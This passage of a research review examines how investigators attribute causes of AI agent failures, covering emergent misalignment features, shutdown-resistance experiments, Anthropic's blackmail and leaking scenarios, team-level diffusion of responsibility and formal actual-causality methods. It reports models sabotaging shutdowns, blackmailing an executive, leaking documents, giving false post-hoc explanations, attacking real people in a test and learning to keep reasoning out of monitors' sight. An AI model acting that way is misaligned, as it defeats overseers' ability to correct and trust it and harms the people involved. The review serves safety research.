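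The two teams studied different models, so nobody can compare their directions unit by unit. But Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models, including ones for sarcasm, deception and personas that people use to get around safety rules. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories would be an earlier cause in the same chain, so this explanation is compatible with the one based on persona features.

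A list of features can still be incomplete. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent misalignment by penalising selected features during fine-tuning. This worked at first, but the misalignment returned with longer training, and the evidence suggested that other directions in the same layer could also carry it. An investigator who saw only the early results would have concluded that the selected features were the whole cause.

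The answer also depends on when researchers intervene. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had a model read identical responses after instructions that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. The differences in the activations gave a small set of "persona" directions, which Nadaf then removed or added at different times.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
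| Fine-tuning on bad advice, no other change | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model | up to 45.4% |

Removing the persona directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The directions therefore seem to have been necessary for the misalignment to develop, but much less important for sustaining it. Two researchers could disagree about whether the persona "causes" the bad answers simply because one intervenes during training and the other afterwards.

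Nadaf's evidence is limited to one model with 14 billion parameters. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs on code, the security-course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the plain version, unlike in the original experiment.

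"Reducing the persona during training" is ambiguous because it can describe different interventions. Removing the direction lowered misalignment, but Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a smaller model away from the persona throughout training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They think the model learned to compensate for the constant steering. They ran each version of the experiment only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

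Other disagreements are factual. Wang and colleagues found that the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in their main comparison. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also casts doubt on whether the feature and direction explanations generalise, because they depend heavily on particular training data. Researchers could settle this by testing the same feature on models fine-tuned on new data whose good and bad examples match in length.

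Experts can also leave out part of the cause when they describe the data. Harmful text in a prompt can produce similar misalignment without any fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps the harmful text the same and varies how it is presented. The misalignment depends strongly on whether the prompt presents the text as behaviour to continue, so "exposure to harmful content" omits an important variable.

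### When somebody knows the true cause

In most of these studies, nobody knows the right answer. To get around this, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit and tested whether different methods could find its connections. The methods scored between 0.28 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scored 0.44. One of the lowest scores came from measuring the exact effect of each connection separately, although that method used fewer examples because it is slow. Mueller and colleagues also point out that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when several change together. So different methods can disagree even when there is a definite right answer.

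In Anthropic's auditing game (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers planted a hidden objective in a language model, and teams with different tools tried to find out what was wrong with it. According to Wang and colleagues, some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem behaviour and trace it to the training data. These teams found the planted cause using learned features that nobody had designed for the task.

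This is good evidence that learned features can lead investigators to a real cause. But the teams only had to identify the objective, and they could name it correctly while disagreeing about which features inside the model represented it. The game also had a single planted cause with a known origin, whereas an ordinary agent that deletes customer records may have no hidden objective.

Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, which made their task easier in one respect. They also ranked features without the misalignment test, using only the increase in each feature's activity on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could have found them by reading what each feature responds to and judging which ones looked dangerous. But Wang and colleagues don't know how well an auditor could work out which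 features cause harm without examples of that harm.

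## Experiments that vary an agent's instructions and setting

Investigators who can't look inside an agent's language model can still change what the model reads. They write a scenario, run it many times, then change one thing and run it many times again. Because the investigators decide which runs get the change, any reliable difference in the failure rate is an effect of that change. But they usually name the change beforehand in a phrase such as "a clearer instruction" or "a threat to the model", and two teams can write very different texts for the same phrase. This happened in 2025, when investigators disagreed about why some models resisted a shutdown.

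### Shutting down in the middle of a task

The nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a few easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 runs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes resisted, at rates as high as 97% even when the instructions explicitly ruled out interference.

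After Palisade announced its first results, some people objected that the models had conflicting instructions, since they couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Palisade then tried stronger wordings, including one that put the shutdown above every other instruction. Resistance fell, but several OpenAI models still resisted often.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built their own version of the environment. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

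| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model, which a newer one will replace | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown message comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

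They also tested o3 and o4-mini in the last three conditions, with about 500 runs each, and neither model ever tried to avoid the shutdown. These zeros are strong evidence, but they don't prove that the behaviour is impossible. A model's true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 runs with no resistance, or about 0.6% after 500.

The 93% of runs that Gemini failed include more than sabotage. It often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which the strict measure also counts as failure. Palisade counted only successful interference. In Palisade's early tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time it was told to allow the shutdown, whereas it failed 16% of the time in DeepMind's version with a warning. The two environments differed in other ways too, but part of this gap comes from the choice of outcome variable, because an agent that looks around before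 letting the shutdown happen fails the strict measure but passes Palisade's.

### Several ways to be clear

DeepMind's researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance they saw, because it disappeared once they made the priorities clear. Palisade had also made the priorities clear, but some of its models still resisted. To find out why, the DeepMind team tested Palisade's clarified instructions in their own environment, where those instructions reduced the resistance less than DeepMind's did.

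A participant in a one-week project run by the course provider BlueDot did the reverse by putting DeepMind-style wording into Palisade's environment. With Palisade's original wording, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own larger test. With the new wording, it never resisted. For this model, then, the difference came from the wording rather than the environment. But Palisade reports that the statement of precedence did not eliminate resistance in every model it tested.

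"Clearer instructions" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, like "higher total cholesterol", and its effects also depend on the model. DeepMind's text changed two things at once by giving the shutdown priority and telling the model to keep asking for the next problem. The researchers added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Stopping was a failure under the strict measure, so some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may have come from telling the model what to do rather than from changing its priorities. The BlueDot test changed even more, rewording the system prompt, the user's message and the questions together.

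Some ways of clarifying an instruction may even make models less likely to follow it. AI developers usually put their instructions in the *system prompt*, a text that the model reads before the user's messages. Schlatter and colleagues found that models consistently obeyed the order to allow a shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, even though OpenAI trains its models to give instructions there priority. In another test, Palisade replaced "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down". Resistance fell in o3 but not in the other models.

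One outside tester started from a different idea, that these models behave as if a hidden grader were scoring them, as happens in training. In the instructions, the tester promised the model points for finishing the task or, once a shutdown notice arrived, for allowing the shutdown. With this wording, adding that the model would never run again did not noticeably increase resistance. The tester had tried many versions on two of the models and reported the best one, so the results for those two may overstate how well the wording works.

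The interpretation of all these results depends on how hard researchers searched for a wording. DeepMind's team revised its instructions after reading what the model wrote in failed runs. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt, and grants that outsiders can't know this and are right to ask. A wording found after a long search can prove that a behaviour is possible, or that instructions can prevent it, but it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour will occur under untuned instructions.

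### Ambiguity or self-preservation

The DeepMind researchers thought their explanation simpler than an innate "survival drive", though they did not claim to have ruled one out. A small invented model makes it clear why they couldn't. Let *t* be the pull of the unfinished task, *v* the value that the model places on staying switched on for its own sake, and *g* the weight of the instruction to allow a shutdown. The model resists if

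*t* + *v* > *g*

Suppose *t* is 3 while the task is unfinished and 0 afterwards. An ordinary warning gives *g* = 2, and a statement of precedence gives *g* = 5.

| | No survival drive (*v* = 0) | Mild survival drive (*v* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warning, task unfinished | 3 > 2, resists | 4 > 2, resists |
| Statement of precedence, task unfinished | 3 < 5, complies | 4 < 5, complies |
| Ordinary warning, task finished | 0 < 2, complies | 1 < 2, complies |

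The behaviour is the same in both columns. These tests would detect a strong survival drive, with *v* above 2, but not a mild one. To detect a mild one, the researcher needs an instruction about as strong as the pull of the task. If *g* is 3.5, for example, the model complies when *v* is 0 and resists when *v* is 1.

Palisade may have come close to this when it told models that the shutdown would destroy their only copy and that they would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. DeepMind saw no effect from a similar threat, but it combined the threat with a statement of precedence that may have been strong enough to hide one. Palisade warns against reading much into its result, because the message was unrealistic and the models probably recognised it as fiction.

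Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, objected to the DeepMind analysis for a different reason. He was interested in *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. In his view, the model had noticed that avoiding the shutdown would help it finish, but this reason was not strong enough to override an explicit instruction. He thought this described the data better than "ambiguity" did. He also doubted that developers could write a separate instruction against every harmful subgoal. He guessed that DeepMind's wording would stop a model from resisting shutdown but not from, say, reporting its user to the government.

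Nanda replied by distinguishing two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, the model sees that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, so it acts to avoid the shutdown. In the general kind, training has given the model a preference for survival that persists across situations. Nanda thought that the narrow kind, together with ordinary instruction-following, explained all the results, and he no longer counted the case as evidence for the general kind. Habryka answered that he had never meant the general kind, and that a model that concludes in each new task that it should stay on worries him about as much as one with a general preference for survival.

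Palisade's position is closer to Nanda's than it appeared in the public argument. A member of its team wrote that the resistance came substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, that Nanda agreed, and that Palisade had never attributed the resistance to a general survival motive.

So instruction ambiguity competes with a general survival drive as an explanation, but it is compatible with narrow self-preservation. The model would have complied if the instructions had ranked the shutdown first, or if the task had already been finished. The ambiguous instructions and the unfinished task are both but-for causes of the resistance, just as the loss of the customer records had several but-for causes. A developer can fix the ambiguity by editing the instructions, but the agent's protection of its task explains why the ambiguity led to resistance rather than a harmless mistake.

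Nanda and Habryka do disagree about what would happen in other situations. Nanda thinks developers who can set an agent's goals and limits in each session can avoid the worst long-term goals fairly easily. His example is a standing rule never to do anything the model's creators would object to if they knew everything about it. Habryka expects that agents with a different goal in each session would still tend to seek power and avoid shutdown. An experiment could provide evidence on this by giving models a general rule that doesn't mention shutdown. Another participant in the discussion asked whether an instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. Nanda said no, because the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

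Others disputed whether the instructions had been ambiguous at all. One reader compared the test to a maths quiz in which the teacher tells students to let anyone who comes for their pen take it. Few people would then hide the pen. The DeepMind team instead compared it to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player naturally suspects that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

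Some evidence for this comes from the model's reasoning just after the shutdown message. Another copy of Gemini classified this reasoning, and people checked a sample of its classifications. The reasoning included speculation about whether the message was part of the challenge in 33% of failed runs without a warning and 89% of those with one. The warning reduced failures from about 930 to 160 per 1,000 runs, so failures with such speculation fell from roughly 310 to 140, while failures without it fell from about 620 to fewer than 20. The single failure rate therefore seems to combine two kinds of failure, and the warning almost eliminated the kind without speculation but only halved the kind with it.

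### Threats and goal conflicts

One reader of the DeepMind analysis asked how it could explain the results of *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic ran in 2025. Most models in these experiments acted to prevent a shutdown even when they had no assigned goal. The models managed email for a fictional company. In the main scenario, a model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each of 16 models and measured how often each one tried to blackmail the executive.

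The researchers varied two factors, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. To create a conflict, they usually told the model to serve American interests and had the company shift to a more global outlook. To remove it, they gave the model no goal and described its replacement as having the same priorities.

| | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only |
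|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |

When there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model tried blackmail. Grok 3 Beta and GPT-4.1 have the same rate in the first column, so an investigator who saw only that column might explain both failures the same way. But removing the goal conflict would have prevented nearly all of GPT-4.1's attempts and fewer than half of Grok's. Removing it made little difference for Claude Opus 4.

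These results are harder to attribute to a conflict between instructions, but they don't establish a survival drive either. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others did not believe the email about the replacement's priorities, or reasoned that removing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well. A model that distrusts the email still perceives a goal conflict, because the researchers controlled the email's text but not how the model interpreted it. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

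Deleting the goal of serving American interests may also have left some of the conflict in place. A test by Wyatt Walls, quoted by thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, suggested that the self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. If such a line stays in the prompt, the model still has a hint that it should protect whatever goals it has.

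"Goal conflict" also covers very different interventions, and nobody can predict the effect of adding one without knowing which goal the model has. In a second scenario, a supposed competitor asked the model for secret documents. Anthropic guaranteed that nobody would replace the model, so self-preservation could not be the motive, and every model still leaked the documents at least occasionally. Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, each of which conflicted with the company's plans. It leaked the documents in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, 57% when it was to serve American interests, and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first.

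Direct prohibitions helped less in Anthropic's tests than in DeepMind's shutdown tests. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, among other things, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate fell from 96% to 75%.

In another variation, a notice asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test. The researchers didn't assign these conclusions, and whatever led the model to one of them may also have affected its behaviour, so the difference doesn't show that believing the situation real causes blackmail. The researchers did choose which runs included the notice, and its effect was large. Based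 on Anthropic's figures, between 16% and 30% of runs with the notice ended in blackmail, compared with at least 86% without it.

Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make two of its own models misbehave, and left models no harmless way to pursue their goals. The rates therefore don't estimate how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in these tests.

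### Causes that belong to a group

Some causes don't appear in any single agent's instructions. An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates one. Groups of nine agents had to share resources, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. In one condition, all nine agents in a group had the same number in their prompts, and in the other, each agent had a different number. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers nine times each, so they had the same set of 216 prompts.

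With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when their members had the same number and 7.25 when the numbers differed. With Gemini, the averages were 5.50 and 7.25. The overall mix of requests hardly changed. With Sol, one option received 160 of the 216 requests in one condition and 158 in the other, but the requests were distributed differently across the groups. Comparing agents one at a time would show almost no difference between the conditions, because the variable that matters is which prompts are in the same group. The effect also depends on the model, since Haiku made the same choice in every condition.

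Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a group-level cause called *diffusion of responsibility*, social psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharge the rest at $500 each, for an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

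Teams caught fewer cases than single agents that used the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The effect of working in a team therefore varies greatly with the task and the model.

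In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Agents were less likely to test the finished program or to try to fix a harm when they found one. Making a single programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system helped in most cases, most reliably when combined with a written safety specification. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did telling them to report concerns to the manager. "Give the agents more responsibility" would therefore be poor advice, because it covers all three of these instructions and only the first reliably helped.

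Srinivasan and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explain. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over five models. The gap fell to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The three behaviours therefore accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, compared with 16% on the news task.

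These percentages are weaker evidence than the effect of adding a safety lead. The researchers assigned the team structure at random, but they only observed whether agents tested, found and fixed things, and they used another language model to do it. For example, with the other behaviours held equal, runs in which an agent found harm scored 18 points lower. Finding harm presumably doesn't make a program more dangerous, and the scores were lower because dangerous programs give agents more harm to find.

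Agents in a team may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four simulated settings, and the remedies differed between settings. When users shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. Many agents in large teams did nothing, and adding a lead helped.

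In a setting where agents placed group orders and bookings, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before, 47% succeeded with a lead and 46% when the researchers simply reran them. The problem was that agents often committed to an order before reading a message about what one of the users wanted. Making them read their messages first raised the success rate to 73%. In a clinic with a full calendar, a set of instructions that included not putting off urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%.

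Letting the agents talk to each other also had mixed effects. With a shared budget, it raised the Opus 5 teams' result from 7% to 30% of the best possible. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, at 81% compared with 69.5%. An investigator could report "poor coordination" as the root cause in all these settings, but that wouldn't help anyone decide what to change.

### Reading the cause off the model's reasoning

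Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is a good source of candidate variables. DeepMind's team learned from Gemini's reasoning that the model was treating the maths problems and the shutdown as being in conflict, and the situation as a possible puzzle. The team accepted the conflict as an explanation only after changing the instructions and seeing the behaviour change.

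Explanations that a model gives afterwards are less reliable. When Palisade asked models to explain their actions, many admitted to the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. One claimed to have followed instructions to override the shutdown, although its instructions had said the opposite. Others said they had put the developer's instructions above the user's request to allow a shutdown. If that were the reason, moving the request into the developer's instructions should have reduced resistance, but when Palisade did this, the same model resisted more often.

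An agent's reasoning during a task can also include a reason that is not a but-for cause of its action. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which a model attacked real people during a security test and described them as simulated. If the model attacked only because of this mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. The researchers added evidence that the people were real to the model's summary of its work so far, and let it continue in a simulation. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules of the test. But it still attacked in every run, even after sixteen additions. An explicit order not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

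The model may have acted on a different view of the situation than the one it gave when asked, so this doesn't prove that the mistake played no part. But an investigator who took the stated reason as the root cause would have recommended giving the model better information, which did not help.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

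One of the institute's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. A decision to protect a task or ignore a warning probably takes much less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, so a model could make one without leaving a trace in its reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when researchers ask them to, although they have trouble sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

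## Replaying a single failure with one thing changed

Running a scenario thousands of times can show what tends to cause a kind of failure. To find what caused one particular failure, an investigator can replay that run with one thing changed and see whether it still fails. This but-for test misses a cause when something else would have produced the failure anyway. Joseph Halpern's 2015 modified definition of an actual cause handles such cases by holding parts of the run fixed at their original values.

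### The definition and the grade

Let φ be the failure. Let X be a set of variables with actual values x, and W a separate set with actual values w*. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. For some choice of W and some other value x′, [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ. In words, the failure would not have happened if X had been x′ and W had stayed as it was.
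3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test.

The definition only gives a yes or a no. Hana Chockler and Halpern had earlier proposed a *degree of responsibility*, which grades causes. In the form that fits the modified definition, the responsibility of a variable Z is

1/k, where k is the smallest possible value of |X| + |W|

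over all the causes X that include Z. So k counts the variables that somebody has to change or hold fixed before the failure depends on Z. If no cause includes Z, its responsibility is 0. On the night of the deleted records, the language model's choice, the wide permissions and the missing confirmation each have a responsibility of 1, because changing any one of them would have been enough.

Now suppose that two agents, A and B, each send a delete command, and that either command is enough:

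D = max(A, B)

Setting A to 0 doesn't save the records, whether or not B is held at its actual value of 1. Only A and B together meet the conditions, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

An engineer then finds a second log that records whose command ran. A's arrived first, and B's found nothing left to delete. Let R be 1 if A's command ran and Q be 1 if B's did:

R = A, Q = B × (1 − R), D = max(R, Q)

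If we set A to 0 and hold Q at 0, the records survive. A is now a cause by itself, with a responsibility of 1/2 because we had to hold one other variable fixed. The pair no longer meets the third condition, and changing B alone never saves the records, so B's responsibility drops from 1/2 to 0. This happens even though the smaller model was correct about D for every combination of A and B. The example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle has the same structure.

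Halpern later proved that under an earlier version of the definition, repeatedly adding variables can make the answer to whether something is a cause keep switching between yes and no, even if the relations among the old variables stay the same. If the definition also takes into account which possibilities are normal, then under suitable assumptions a yes can become a no but can't change back. The modified definition is more stable in one respect, since a single variable that counts as a cause stays one when others are added. The old choice of X and W still works in the larger model. B could lose its status only because it had been half of a pair.

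Splitting a variable also changes responsibility. The wide permissions had a responsibility of 1. If we replace them with the two overlapping grants of access, each grant has a responsibility of 1/2, and ten overlapping grants would have 1/10 each. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) notes the same effect for backups. A cause with one backup has a responsibility of 1/2 and a cause with ten has 1/11, so an investigator who records one backup mechanism as ten separate neurons, all of which have to be held fixed, will lower the responsibility of the real fault from 1/2 to 1/11. In Ko's view, responsibility is meaningful only if each backup is a single component, and sparse autoencoder features come closer to this than neurons do. But larger autoencoders tend to split features into finer ones, so responsibility would depend on the size of the autoencoder.

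### A robot with a backup

Ko's paper on robots controlled by neural networks argues that research on the inside of these networks mostly finds general causes, whereas an accident investigation needs the actual cause. A toy example shows how much the two can differ.

A robot drives at 1 m/s towards a person 2 m away, and the failure is coming within 0.3 m of them. Ten times a second, the network sets the robot's acceleration:

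*a* = −2*h*(1 − *s*) + *g*

The hazard signal *h* is 1 when a person is in view, and it triggers the brakes. The suppressor *s* blocks braking while the robot has a task to do. The drive *g* pushes the robot back up to its target speed, and equals 4(1 − *v*) whenever the speed *v* is below 1. Ko made the suppressor faulty, so it is always 1. The robot therefore never brakes, its speed never drops, and the drive stays at 0. After 1.7 seconds the robot has covered 1.7 m and breaches the safety distance.

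Suppose an investigator repairs the suppressor for the first step only, by setting *s* to 0. The robot brakes for a tenth of a second, then the drive brings it back up to speed, and the breach comes 0.1 seconds later. If the investigator keeps *s* at 0 throughout, the acceleration is −2 + 4(1 − *v*), which is zero at 0.5 m/s. The robot settles at that speed and breaches the safety distance at 3.3 seconds. Braking stops the robot only if the investigator also holds the drive at 0, its value in the actual run. The robot then stops after about half a second and 0.25 m. So the suppressor is an actual cause with W = {*g*}, and its responsibility is 1/2.

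Ko compares what researchers would conclude from several common methods:

| Method | Result | What the researcher would name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the hazard | The network registers the person | *h*, which was working |
| Hide the person from the camera | No change, since *s* blocks braking anyway | Nothing |
| Change *s* for one step and read the acceleration | Full braking | *s*, until a replay shows the breach still happens |
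| Change *s* at every step | Breach at 3.3 seconds | Nothing |
| Steer *s* towards 0 by any amount | Breach still happens | Nothing |
| Change *s* and hold *g* at 0 | No breach | *s* |

According to Ko, causal abstraction also misses the suppressor because researchers who use it don't look for backups to hold fixed in the particular incident.

Some of these results answer different questions. The probe correctly shows that the network registered the person, and the change to a single step correctly shows that the suppressor affects acceleration. They conflict only if somebody presents them as the cause of the breach. An investigator whose only variable was the robot's acceleration would also be correct to assign it a responsibility of 1, because setting it to −2 until the robot stops prevents the breach.

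The repair also has to cover more than the actual cause. Replacing only the suppressor would leave a robot that still runs into people. Ko therefore says a fix must address both the suppressor and the drive, even though the drive was idle throughout the accident and was not a cause of it.

The test that finds the suppressor relies on a situation this network would never produce, a slow-moving robot whose drive stays idle. Ko accepts that a verdict becomes less reliable as the replay departs further from what happened. The example also comes from a position paper without experiments on real robots. Ko knew the fault from having written the equations, and assumed a simulator that reproduces the accident exactly. In a real network, an investigator might have to search for the backup among millions of features, including idle ones.

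### Obstacles as variables

Several other studies from 2026 apply the same theory to simulated self-driving cars, but they treat the network that steers the car as a black box. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) give each obstacle on a track a variable that is 1 if the obstacle is there and 0 if not. They then search for a smallest set of obstacles that makes the car crash in the same way on an otherwise empty track. Even on tracks with 15 obstacles, the median set had only three.

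Before this search begins, they choose to hold the shape of the track fixed, so a sharp bend can't turn out to be a cause. They also choose to count a crash as the same failure only if the car hits the same obstacle. In one example, the car still crashes after they remove an obstacle, but it hits a different one. By their definition, the removal changed the outcome, but an investigator who counted every crash as the same failure would say it made no difference.

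Reproducing a crash and preventing it can also involve different obstacles. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash that can be reproduced with obstacles 3, 5 and 6 or with obstacles 1, 5 and 6, so removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash. Removing 1 and 3 together does, although those two would not cause it by themselves. An engineer should therefore report 3, 5 and 6 as a test case for the next version of the software, but 1 and 3 if the goal is to make the track safe.

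The grade depends on what the variables allow people to do to an obstacle. In Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, removing any one of five obstacles prevents a certain crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1. The researchers then replace the variables for presence with variables for position, and define responsibility as

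1/(1 + *d*)

where *d* is the size of the smallest change of position that prevents the crash and involves the obstacle. The five grades become 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.90. The three highest belong to the obstacles that together reproduce the crash. These numbers are estimates from 200 random changes, and they also depend on how the researchers measure distance.

None of these methods can find a fault inside the controller. In Ko's example, the person is the only obstacle, and removing the person prevents the breach. An investigator with these variables would therefore give the person a responsibility of 1, and the faulty suppressor would not appear in the report. Yaacov and colleagues avoid this kind of answer in their tests by keeping the obstacle that the car hits in place, but doing the same for Ko's robot would leave nothing to vary.

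Investigators can also change what other road users do. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) use a language model to query a driving simulator, for example by removing a vehicle or making it change lanes at a certain moment. In their illustration, the model's explanation is that one car changed lanes because another had moved into its path and slowed it down. They say their approach isn't suited to explaining the agents' inner workings. It translates long sequences of steering and acceleration values into named manoeuvres, because language models have trouble reasoning about the raw numbers. The language model would therefore have difficulty proposing a cause that matches none of the named manoeuvres.

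### Changing a token or its meaning

With a language agent, an investigator has to decide how large a piece of its behaviour to change. The smallest piece is usually a *token*, a word or part of a word. A language model gives every possible next token a score and then picks one partly at random. Mathematically, this is the same as adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the token *v* with the largest (score*ᵥ* + noise*ᵥ*)

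To replay a choice, researchers can work out what noise would have led to the token the model chose, then change the prompt and use the same noise again.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, think this often preserves the wrong thing. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The replay puts the agent in a jungle with a lion instead, where option 2 is to face the lion. It reuses the noise that favoured the token "2", so having hidden from the bear makes the agent more likely to face the lion.

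Pona and colleagues add a variable for what the action means, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. They infer the noise from the meaning instead of the token, predict the meaning of the action in the new scene, and choose among the actions that have that meaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would normally pick options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the agent's caution in the woods raises the probability of a cautious action to 0.9, options 1 and 3 rise to 0.45 each and option 2 falls to 0.1.

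The variable for meaning can come from an expert or from a language model that sorts the texts into groups. Pona and colleagues tried both on short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, a language model they had altered to write about women instead of men. They wanted to know how often the alteration also changed the rest of the biography.

| Source of the variable | Changed when replaying tokens | Changed when replaying meaning |
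|---|---|---|
| Expert (the person's profession) | 40% | 4% |
| Learned groups | 38% | 12% |

Replaying meaning gives steadier results with both variables, partly because the method uses the same variable that the researchers then check for changes. The two rows also aren't directly comparable, since one uses a profession and the other a learned group. The choice of variable depends on an assumption about the agent too. For example, "courage" gives a sensible answer about the lion only if an agent that hides from a bear also tends to be cautious with lions.

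### Changing a step

A larger unit to change is a whole step of a run, such as a search or a calculation. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model suggest three corrected versions of each step of a failed run. They substitute each version, keep the earlier steps as they were, and work out what would have happened afterwards. A step scores 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise. Among the successful corrections, they keep the one that changes the fewest words. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%.

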